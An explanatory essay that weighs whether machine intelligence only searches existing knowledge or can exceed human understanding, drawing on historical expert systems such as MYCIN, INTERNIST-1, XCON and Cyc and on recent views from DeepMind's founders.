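# Is machine intelligence a tool for searching existing knowledge, or can it exceed human understanding?

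## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that takes knowledge and reasoning when people do it. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University wrote one of its best-known early programs, MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antibiotics by applying a few hundred rules from medical specialists. Fifty years later, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements a proof that an OpenAI system constructed without specialists writing rules for reaching the result. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

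People disagree about how fundamentally the two programs differ. In the "search view", machine intelligence searches, sorts and recombines what people already know, and the theorem-proving model is a far better version of MYCIN. In the "no-ceiling view", a general-purpose system, one that handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, can come to understand far more than an educated person.

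### Who holds the two views

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give the search view its strongest current form. They group large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up what thousands of producers and buyers know, though none of them knows the whole, and a large model does something similar with text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues grant that models reorganise their material in new ways and could bring out patterns that no single person sees. But they deny that the models have any conception of truth and falsity, or that more data and computing power will turn them into intelligent agents.

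Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defends the no-ceiling view with an argument from physics. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg compares a brain with a data centre. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw 200 megawatts, ten million times as much. Signals travel at about 30 metres per second in the brain and at up to the speed of light in a data centre, which is also ten million times as fast. Channels in the cortex carry perhaps 100 or 200 pulses a second, against ten billion in electronics. Legg concludes that human intelligence is no more an upper limit than human strength, which cranes already exceed. The figures show that there is physical room for intelligence beyond the brain's, but not that any present method of building AI will achieve it, since a data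 centre running payroll software has the same physical advantages. Legg makes the conclusion conditional on a growing understanding of how to build such systems, and accepts that some tasks may be so hard to compute that machines never do them much better than people.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of the laboratory, also expects machines to match the whole range of human thought. This is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but he and Legg set different thresholds for it. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis reserves the term for a system with every cognitive capability of the human mind, including the ability to make discoveries like Einstein's. Legg calls that standard "full AGI" and uses a lower one, "minimal AGI", for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Superintelligence is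 beyond both, and Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, describe it as more capable than large organisations of people. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A month earlier, Legg had said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

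The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not seek truth for itself, since brains do. Hassabis calls AI a tool for the next decade or so, with people supplying the hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues concede that progress may level off near the human level. The camps still disagree about whether systems that learn from the human record are already on course to go beyond it.

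### How the programs work

An expert system is a program that performs one specialist task using explicit facts and rules, usually written by people. The wider term, knowledge-based system, covers any program that reasons from such rules. An expert system has a knowledge base, which stores the facts and rules, and a separate inference engine, which applies them to a case. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* gives the example of a knowledge base containing the rule that all men are mortal. Given the fact that Socrates is a man, the engine can add the fact that Socrates is mortal. Programmers call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question "Is Socrates mortal?", finds the rule that would settle it, and checks whether Socrates is a man. If the knowledge base doesn't have the answer, the program prompts the user for it. The program can also display the rules it used,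 so the user can check how it reached a conclusion.

An expert system's reasoning engine can be separated from its knowledge. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, describes EMYCIN, which was MYCIN with its medical knowledge removed. Developers could add new rules to the remaining engine to build an expert system on another subject.

A language model uses a neural network instead of such a list of rules. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to calculate an output from an input. Developers feed it enormous quantities of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to give the word that did come next a higher probability. After a vast number of these steps, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly, and its numbers hold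 a compressed and imperfect record of the patterns in the text. Farrell and colleagues borrow a comparison with the JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding detail. Tens of thousands of workers then rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely.

Developers of recent models also train them by trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by testing whether a number is right or whether computer code passes its tests. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to success. Because the reward comes from the check, the model can be rewarded for a method that nobody has written down. The training may equally do no more than make the model better at using methods it picked up from books, and the description of the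 training alone doesn't show which of these happens.

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing in its training data was written. The cutoff helps to separate retrieval, which is producing an answer that already exists in the sources, reworded or not, from discovery, which is producing a true statement that was not in them. The model may have absorbed any answer published before the cutoff. If it can search the web while it works, it may also find answers published later, so the cutoff can't rule out retrieval. Hassabis has proposed using a cutoff to test for discovery, by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 (1911 in the version Kanchwala reports) and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

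### What "bounded" can mean

Someone who calls machine intelligence bounded may mean that it works in only one domain. Legg suggested the word "general" in AGI with this limit in mind, at a time when a typical program played poker or turned text into speech and did nothing else. They may also mean that a system contains nothing beyond what people have recorded, which is the central claim of the search view. Or they may mean that the system is a tool, which answers or computes on request and leaves the choice of action to a person, rather than an agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

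MYCIN had all these limits, which is perhaps why people confuse them. Other systems have only some of them. A web search engine covers every subject, but it returns only what somebody has posted and takes no action on it. A chess engine plays only one game, but it finds moves that no record contains. A warehouse program that reorders stock when the shelves run low acts without asking anybody, but it follows rules that its owner wrote. So a model that writes competently about both tax law and beetles is broader than MYCIN, but that alone is no reason to think it can go beyond what humans have recorded.

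### What it means to exceed an educated person

"Exceeds human understanding" is just as loose, because it can mean three things, each with a different standard of comparison. A system exceeds people in breadth if it knows more than one well-read person. It exceeds them in discovery if it finds something that no one who has worked on the problem knew. It exceeds them in comprehension if it produces something that the best specialists cannot follow, even with time to study it.

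Breadth and discovery can occur separately, as some familiar devices show. A large library's catalogue covers more books than anyone could read in a lifetime, so in a sense it exceeds every reader in breadth. But it discovers nothing, and any visitor can understand an entry. A pocket calculator has no breadth, but when it multiplies two arbitrary eight-digit numbers, it very likely produces a true statement that nobody has written down before. By the definition above, that is a discovery, but a worthless one, because anyone with a pencil could have reached it by a routine taught in school. Newness is therefore a weak test unless one also asks how hard the result was to get and whether capable people had tried.

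A chess engine can recommend a move that looks senseless to a grandmaster but wins the game twenty moves later. The grandmaster can check the move by playing the line through, yet may still be unable to explain why it works in terms that would help in another game. People can verify a result without understanding it, so a machine can exceed human understanding even when people can check what it produces.

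Hassabis also divides discovery into solving difficult problems that others have posed and coming up with questions worth asking, which he considers much harder. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, found a new strategy, but Hassabis would want to see a system invent a game as elegant as Go.

### What each view leads one to expect

The views make different forecasts about most kinds of evidence, though not about all.

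| Evidence | If the search view is right | If the no-ceiling view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, in trials and in daily use | Programs do about as well as the specialists behind their rules, and people must keep the rules up to date | Hand-written rules hold the programs back, and systems that learn for themselves shed that limit |
| Discovery programs | New findings join up facts already on record, and people pick the questions | Findings grow deeper as systems become more general, and people steer less |
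| Theory | A model's sources set a limit on what it can produce | Some mechanism, such as trial and reward, lets a model do better than its sources |
| Experiments that restrict training data | Performance drops sharply as tasks move away from the data | Models solve some tasks whose solutions the data did not contain |
| Mathematics | Apparent breakthroughs prove to be old results or routine combinations of known methods | Systems settle problems that specialists had failed to settle, and in time pose good new ones |
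| Results that are hard to follow | Specialists can soon explain every correct result in familiar terms | Correct results pile up that specialists can check and cannot explain |
| Tests against educated people | Machines lead on recall and fall behind on unfamiliar work | The lead spreads from recall to reasoning and to learning new skills |
| Tools and agents | Systems go on depending on people for goals and judgement | Systems take over longer stretches of work and choose their own steps |

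A high score on a broad test of facts does little to settle the question, because both sides expect it. The same is true of a useful new link between two published findings, a possibility Farrell and colleagues explicitly allow for.

Each view can also be stated so that no evidence could count against it. Every proof builds on earlier mathematics, so a defender of the search view could call any new theorem a recombination of old ones. By that standard, Einstein was also searching when he developed general relativity, since it uses a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the 1850s. The search view is testable only if some result would count against it, and a reasonable candidate is the solution of a problem that specialists had worked on for years with the same literature. The no-ceiling view is largely a claim about systems that nobody has built yet, so no failure today can refute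 it, but a weakness that persists from one generation of systems to the next can count against it. In the Google DeepMind interview of December 2025, Legg named two weaknesses that could serve as tests, learning new skills over a long period and reasoning about what a picture shows, and he expected developers to deal with both within a number of years.

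## Trials of expert systems against human specialists

### Why researchers turned to specialist knowledge

In the late 1950s and the 1960s, many AI researchers looked for general methods that would work on any problem. The best-known result, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and searched for an operation that would reduce it. The method could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. In most practical problems, though, the number of possible sequences of steps grows so fast that a program guided only by such a method runs out of time.

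DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in 1965, faced this difficulty in chemistry. Its task, as Shadbolt describes it, was to infer the structure of an unknown compound from measurements such as its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records how heavy they are. A chemist who knows which atoms a molecule contains must still find out how they join together, and the possibilities can be very numerous: 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can join in 366,319 ways. DENDRAL generated candidate structures systematically, but it used chemists' rules about how molecules break to avoid most of the hopeless ones. It then predicted the spectrum that each remaining candidate would give and compared the prediction with the measurement. Generating and testing was a simple method, and the chemists' rules made it practical. (A later companion program, Meta-DENDRAL,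 derived rules of this kind from data.)

Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's builders, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge of its subject, and much less from its method of reasoning. If he was right, an expert system should be about as good as the knowledge people supply, whatever reasoning method it uses. Feigenbaum also coined the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of putting expertise into programs, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*.

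### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

A doctor treating a serious infection often has to choose a drug before anyone knows the cause. According to *Production Rules for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, a blood sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but the laboratory needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the organism. The expert system MYCIN was meant to give the doctor a specialist's advice in the meantime.

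van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of its rules in English. The rule has three conditions: the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold the purple dye in a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen. If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium. A second rule, from Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, takes over from that conclusion and lists drugs to consider, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 each and erythromycin well behind at 0.57. MYCIN had 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

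The inference engine worked backwards from a goal to the questions it put to the doctor. In one consultation that van Melle reproduces, the program asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood sample. The question seems remote from treatment, but the engine arrived at it like this:

1. The goal was to find out which organisms needed treatment. One rule concluded that an organism did if the infection and the organism's identity were known and the organism was causing significant disease.
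2. To establish significant disease, the engine retrieved another rule. An organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably causing disease (0.9), provided that it was not a contaminant, meaning a stray microbe that had got into the sample.
3. To decide whether the organism was a contaminant, the engine retrieved a third rule. If the sample was blood, the organism was gram-positive and the laboratory had added penicillinase, there was weak evidence (0.4) of contamination.
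4. The record already gave the source of the sample and the result of the stain. No rule could supply the missing fact about penicillinase, so the program asked.

A doctor who typed WHY saw the third rule, and could type WHY again to trace the reasoning back to the goal. If the doctor didn't know the answer, the engine ignored the rule and tried others.

According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, DENDRAL's rules were either satisfied or not, but the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Shortliffe and his colleagues therefore gave each conclusion a certainty factor from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), which MYCIN's inference engine used in two calculations.

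The first dealt with doubt about a rule's conditions. The engine multiplied the certainty of the least certain condition by the strength of the rule. If a doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but gave growth without oxygen a certainty of only 0.8, the first rule above would support *Bacteroides* at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The engine dropped a rule if the certainty of its least certain condition was 0.2 or lower.

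The second calculation combined rules that pointed to the same conclusion. If two rules supported it with strengths X and Y, the combined strength was X + Y(1 − X). For rules of 0.7 and 0.4, this gives

0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82.

The first rule's support of 0.7 is 0.3 short of certainty, and the second rule's support of 0.4 closes 40% of that gap, which brings the total to 0.82. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result, since 0.4 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.82.

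Evidence against a conclusion needed a different formula. The engine originally subtracted the total opposition from the total support, which let one opposing rule outweigh many favourable ones. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold for keeping it. From about 1977 the engine instead added the positive and negative numbers and divided the result by one minus the smaller of their absolute values, which left the same conclusion at about 0.99. In the worked example, a new rule of −0.4 would turn 0.82 into 0.42 ÷ 0.6 = 0.7, exactly cancelling the earlier rule of 0.4.

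Certainty factors don't always behave like probabilities, though they look like them. Ten weak rules of 0.3 each would combine to 0.97, even if a specialist who saw all ten findings would not be nearly certain. The formula also treats every rule as independent evidence, so it counts a fact twice when two rules depend on it. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which are based on probability theory, to avoid many of these limitations.

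### The meningitis trial

MYCIN's builders had trouble finding out how good its advice was. In two early studies of blood infections, specialists approved about 75% of its recommendations. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes this as disappointing to the team, which had hoped for 90%. But the judges knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that a computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The team also didn't know what score a human specialist would have received from the same judges.

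Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, all of infectious meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. Eight people at Stanford read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the subject, a hospital resident and a medical student. None of them had worked on MYCIN, and they had no time limit and could use any reference books. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

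Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each judge first recorded the treatment they would choose, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were favourable | Cases, out of 10, in which a majority of judges approved | Cases, out of 10, in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
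|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who had treated the patient | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two favourable ratings out of 80. The researchers' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good (p < 0.01), which is unsurprising given that a student scored 30%. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. The judges also disagreed often. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription 59% of the time, while two people approving slightly over half of the prescriptions at random would agree about 50% of the time. When the analysts scored the judges' own treatments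 by the other judges' verdicts, half of the judges did better than the top prescriber. They may have had an unfair advantage, since nothing stopped a judge from reading the ten prescriptions before writing down a choice. The safest reading is that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as good specialists did.

The details of the cases make this result more impressive than the narrow margin suggests. MYCIN caught the cause of a tuberculous case that five of the nine human prescribers missed. Like MYCIN, the doctors at the county hospital covered every treatable cause, but they did so partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN failed to win a majority of the judges in three cases, one of them a four-four split. It had recommended penicillin alone in all three, and the judges who preferred another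 treatment usually chose a combination of two drugs.

Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's success to the breadth and consistency of its knowledge. Its rules drew on several specialists, published cases and hundreds of hospital records, and the builders kept them up to date. One case called for a drug combination that had appeared only in recent specialist journals. MYCIN also checked every time for rare diseases that a tired doctor may forget. A program can therefore outdo individual specialists without containing anything unknown to the profession, by combining what several of them know and applying all of it to every patient.

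A test that scores agreement with specialists can show that a program has reached their level, but it is almost useless for showing that the program has surpassed them. In the MYCIN trial, the team counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if, as *The Problem of Evaluation* puts it, both "turned out to be wrong". They chose this standard because patients sometimes die after the best available treatment and recover after a poor one. But if MYCIN had found a treatment better than any the profession knew, the judges would probably have marked it unacceptable.

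### How far the knowledge did the work

MYCIN's builders also used its rules to test Feigenbaum's claim. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases with cruder certainty factors. When they rounded every rule's factor to the nearest fifth, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended drugs changed in none. When they allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. The exact factors evidently mattered much less than which findings the rules connected with which organisms.

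This supports Feigenbaum only in part. The certainty factors came from specialists, so Clancey and Cooper were making part of the knowledge less precise without changing the method of combining it. Imprecision also mattered less in this subject because one antibiotic often kills many kinds of bacteria. More direct evidence is that backward chaining, a simple and well-known method, was enough for specialist-level advice. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this somewhat surprising, as it had been with DENDRAL, and adds that other ways of ordering the same inferences would have worked equally well.

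*Major Lessons from This Work* also describes MYCIN's reasoning as a form of search through a list of 120 organisms that its builders had drawn up in advance. The program could in principle have gone down the list and checked the evidence for and against each one. If it settled on six organisms, there were more than three billion possible combinations, although most would make no medical sense. Its answer for a particular patient might therefore be a combination that nobody had written down, but it could include only organisms on the list.

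MYCIN's builders thought that its rule-based approach suited problems with a fixed list of answers, a limited vocabulary and a scope narrow enough for people to write the rules in a reasonable time. Meningitis met those conditions. The researchers chose all ten patients in the trial because they had infectious meningitis, so the trial does not show what MYCIN would have recommended for a patient whose headache had another cause.

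### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

The physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried a much larger domain at the University of Pittsburgh. Their program, INTERNIST-1, diagnosed diseases across internal medicine, including several in the same patient. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that its knowledge base contained more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results. The knowledge base took 15 person-years to build, or roughly seven working days per disease, and still covered only 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in the field.

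Each disease had a profile of findings, with one number for how strongly a finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. A third number, the same for every disease, recorded how important it was to explain the finding. The program converted these numbers into points. For alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, certain protein clumps in a liver sample added 20 points and recent drinking added 10. Most people with the disease lose their appetite, so the program subtracted 15 if the patient had not. It subtracted another 10 for a finding of medium importance that the disease could not explain, so on these four items alone alcoholic hepatitis would score 5.

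The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. The program accepted the leading disease if its score was at least 90 points above its nearest competitor's, and asked further questions if the gap was smaller. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest.

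Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 case records from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969 as diagnostic challenges. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The researchers gave the program only the findings available to the case discussant, the expert who reasons through the case before the pathologist reveals the answer. They then compared its diagnoses with those of the discussants and the hospital's own clinicians.

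| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), against 28 (65%) for the clinicians and 35 (81%) for the discussants. Most of the correct diagnoses came from pathologists, so this trial, unlike MYCIN's, could have shown the program to be better than both groups. The program made seven correct diagnoses that the clinicians or the discussant had missed, but Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for use with patients.

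The choice of cases also helped the program. The researchers reviewed 42 published cases and rejected 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each. They thought it unfair to test the program on a disease it could not name, and the exclusion made sense for finding faults in its reasoning. The human doctors, however, had faced these patients without any such screening. If the test had included all 42 cases, INTERNIST-1 would have missed at least one major diagnosis in each of the 23 rejected cases, however good its reasoning was.

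Some of its mistakes came from gaps and errors in the disease profiles, as one would expect from Feigenbaum's claim, but the most serious had more to do with how the program reasoned. In six instances it attributed a finding to the wrong cause. Once it had accepted a diagnosis, it attributed every matching finding on the profile to that disease, and the profiles did not separate a disease's causes from its effects. In one case the patient had low blood potassium, which can help bring on a brain disturbance that occurs in liver failure. The program treated the low potassium as a result of the disturbance and never looked for its cause. It also could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared or reason about where organs lie. In another case it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with an inflamed pancreas.

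Adding more entries of the same kind would not have fixed these faults. Miller and colleagues wanted to reorganise the knowledge around causes and replace the procedure that took one problem at a time. Good rules could make up for a crude method in a narrow domain, but in a broad one the method itself limited the system. MYCIN's rules were shallow in the same way. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes such rules as a condensed form of deeper models of disease, and only those models can justify them. A specialist who knows why a rule holds may notice when it does not apply to a particular patient.

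### Whether matching a specialist means exceeding an educated person

A specialist in meningitis knows far more about treating it than a generally educated person does. MYCIN matched the specialists, which may seem to imply that a program had already exceeded an educated person's understanding by 1979.

The trial directly supports the inference that MYCIN outperformed an educated person, but only on the task tested. The medical student had just finished six weeks' training in infectious diseases and could consult any textbook, but received less than half as many favourable ratings as MYCIN. An educated person with no medical training would presumably have done worse. But MYCIN's advantage covered only a few infections, and it fell short of an educated person on nearly everything else. It could not read a newspaper, bring up a child or learn a new subject, as the specialists could.

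MYCIN did not exceed human understanding either. Its rules were short statements that a doctor could read, and its calculations needed only school arithmetic. Someone with all 500 rules, the laboratory results and enough time could have worked through a case by hand and reached the same recommendation. MYCIN gave better advice than that person could have given unaided, as a good reference book would, but unlike a book it also worked out which rules applied to the patient.

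If one program can match a meningitis specialist, a thousand programs could match a thousand specialists, and together they would plausibly store more knowledge than any educated person. But patients do not arrive sorted by speciality, so something would have to choose which programs to consult and how to combine answers that affect one another. INTERNIST-1 was weakest at this kind of work, even within one branch of medicine. Miller and colleagues also remark that nobody had yet succeeded in adapting a diagnostic program built for a limited domain to more general use.

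## Expert systems in everyday use

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, although it performed well in comparisons with specialists. The best-known expert system in daily use did more mundane work at Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer.

### XCON and the one-of-a-kind order

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where every part would go. The company had failed three times to automate this work when John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on a rule-based program in December 1978. He called it R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

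The program took a customer's order for a VAX, one of Digital's lines of computers, and added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes its output as a set of diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together and connected. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) gives one of the program's rules. If the program is placing circuit boards in slots, the next board is one that connects terminals, and a suitable row of slots has enough room, the program checks whether there is also panel space for the board.

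Unlike MYCIN, which reasoned backwards from a goal, XCON worked forwards from the order to the finished layout. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible continuations at each, so the number of conceivable paths had 478 digits. Once XCON had enough rules, it could choose a correct next step every time and never had to go back, although McDermott had expected it to try arrangements and undo the ones that failed. XCON therefore did very little searching in the programmer's sense. It still fits well with the view that machine intelligence is a tool for searching existing knowledge, because its rules came from Digital's manuals and engineers.

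Before using the program, Digital had six experts check its output for the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of those were in details that the human configurers did not work out. The experts thought the program would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. It went into regular use in January 1980. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it configured over 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports a total of 80,000 orders by then, with 95 to 98% accuracy.

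Middlesex University puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year, while a University of Auckland course text says that Digital claimed about $40 million in avoided mistakes. Both figures are second-hand, so it is safer to say only that XCON saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Savings on that scale are plausible because customers paid only once their machines were running, and one missing part could delay payment. The technical editors who had configured the machines kept their jobs and spent more of their time on unusual orders.

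XCON regularly produced layouts that nobody had drawn before, but they were new only in the way that a calculator's answer to an arbitrary multiplication is new. An expert could check a layout in about an hour. The program was faster and more consistent than the people who wrote its rules, which made it very useful for its narrow job.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Getting expertise out of people and into rules is slow and costly, a problem AI researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. McDermott's account of 1979 shows why. McDermott spent several days at Digital learning the job, took home two manuals, and in about three months wrote 250 rules, which were enough for simple orders. McDermott guessed from the program's mistakes on harder orders that these rules contained half the knowledge it needed, but they contained only a third. By the end of September the program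 had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic task.

The experts could not simply have dictated the missing 500 rules. McDermott gave the program an order, showed the result to an expert, and waited for an objection. The two then worked out when the program's action was wrong and what it should do instead. These conversations usually brought up related knowledge that the expert had not thought to mention, so one error often led to several new rules.

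Knowledge was also scattered at Xerox, where engineers began an expert system called Pride in 1984 to help design the mechanisms that move paper through copiers. Bobrow and colleagues report that no single engineer had all the expertise the builders needed. Some engineers could produce plausible designs but could not analyse them, and others mainly analysed their colleagues' work. The builders had to combine what these people knew before they could write it down. Pride could then give a designer access to expertise from several departments, the same advantage MYCIN had over individual specialists.

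### Upkeep

Digital had to keep adding to and revising XCON's rules. The system had about 3,500 rules when Bobrow and colleagues described it, after more than 50 person-years of work, and the total had reached 6,200 after seven years. Digital estimated that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year. If the same share of the rules changed, its staff had to revise about ten or twelve every working day.

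Much of this work extended the program rather than correcting errors. Bobrow and colleagues report that, of 2,500 rules Digital added to the first working version, about 35% dealt with new types of computer and another 15% extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables. The other half refined what the program already covered. A new rule could also interact badly with old ones, so that staff had to redesign a whole group of rules. Digital gave named people responsibility for each type of fault, and eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to change.

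This was disappointing because easy revision was one of the main attractions of keeping knowledge in separate rules. Digital had the money and motive to pay for constant revision, but a hospital might not. When John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some said yes, if somebody kept it current. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the example of Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after Stanford had finished the program. A doctor who entered the name of the bacterium would have received the message "unrecognized response".

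### Brittleness and the cholera patient

The doctor could at least tell from that message that something was wrong. McCarthy worried more about cases where a program gives no such warning. He called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limits.

McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera kills through loss of fluid, which continues while the antibiotic is working. McCarthy accepted that a doctor would know this and treat the diarrhoea as well. He thought MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked.

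A rule such as "in cholera, replace fluids" would fix this one case, but McCarthy thought the problem was more fundamental. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death. Its rules went straight from findings to treatment without predicting what would happen to the patient, so it could not answer a question such as "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" To handle cholera properly, a program would also have to represent two processes happening at once. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), another part of the same lecture, calls finding a convenient way to do this a major unsolved problem.

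McCarthy also doubted that rules like MYCIN's could represent common sense. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use this fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or predict that a dog will hear an intruder on the gravel. A rule in an expert system normally ties a fact to one of these uses, so the system's builders would have to write the fact again for each of the others.

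Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, liked to tell a less serious story about the same weakness. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) reports that a 1980s computer program diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles. A child would know that cars do not catch measles, but nobody writing medical rules would think to include that.

### Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense

In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat says that by about 1983 nearly every branch of AI had hit "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense. He concluded that the solution was to supply the missing knowledge. In 1984 he began a project called Cyc at MCC, a Texas research consortium funded by its member companies, to write down what people know about the everyday world in a form a computer could reason with.

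Lenat (1995) describes Cyc as an expert system whose domain covers all everyday objects and actions. Its builders entered, for example, that a person has to be awake to eat, that nobody can remember events that have not happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought such statements were unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because every writer assumes that the reader knows them, so people would have to enter them by hand.

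In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a recorded meeting of expert-system pioneers, Lenat recalls how he estimated the size of the task. Allen Newell, a creator of the General Problem Solver, considered how many things a child could learn by age ten. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, started from the number of words in a dictionary, and the computer scientist Alan Kay started from the number of articles in an encyclopedia. All three arrived at about a million rules, which Lenat thought his team could write in under ten years. By 2018 Cyc had about 25 million rules, had cost about $200 million, and employed 65 people, most of them with doctorates in philosophy.

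The team also had to abandon rules like MYCIN's, much as McCarthy's argument would suggest. Lenat found that recording what experts said required a language nearly as expressive as English, including statements about what people believe, intend and dread. He adopted a much richer logic, but reasoning in it could take impossibly long. The team therefore stopped requiring the whole knowledge base to be consistent. They divided it into contexts that were each roughly consistent, so that a statement true in a work of fiction did not have to agree with one about the real world. Cyc could then look for arguments for and against an answer within a time limit, instead of attempting a strict proof that might never finish.

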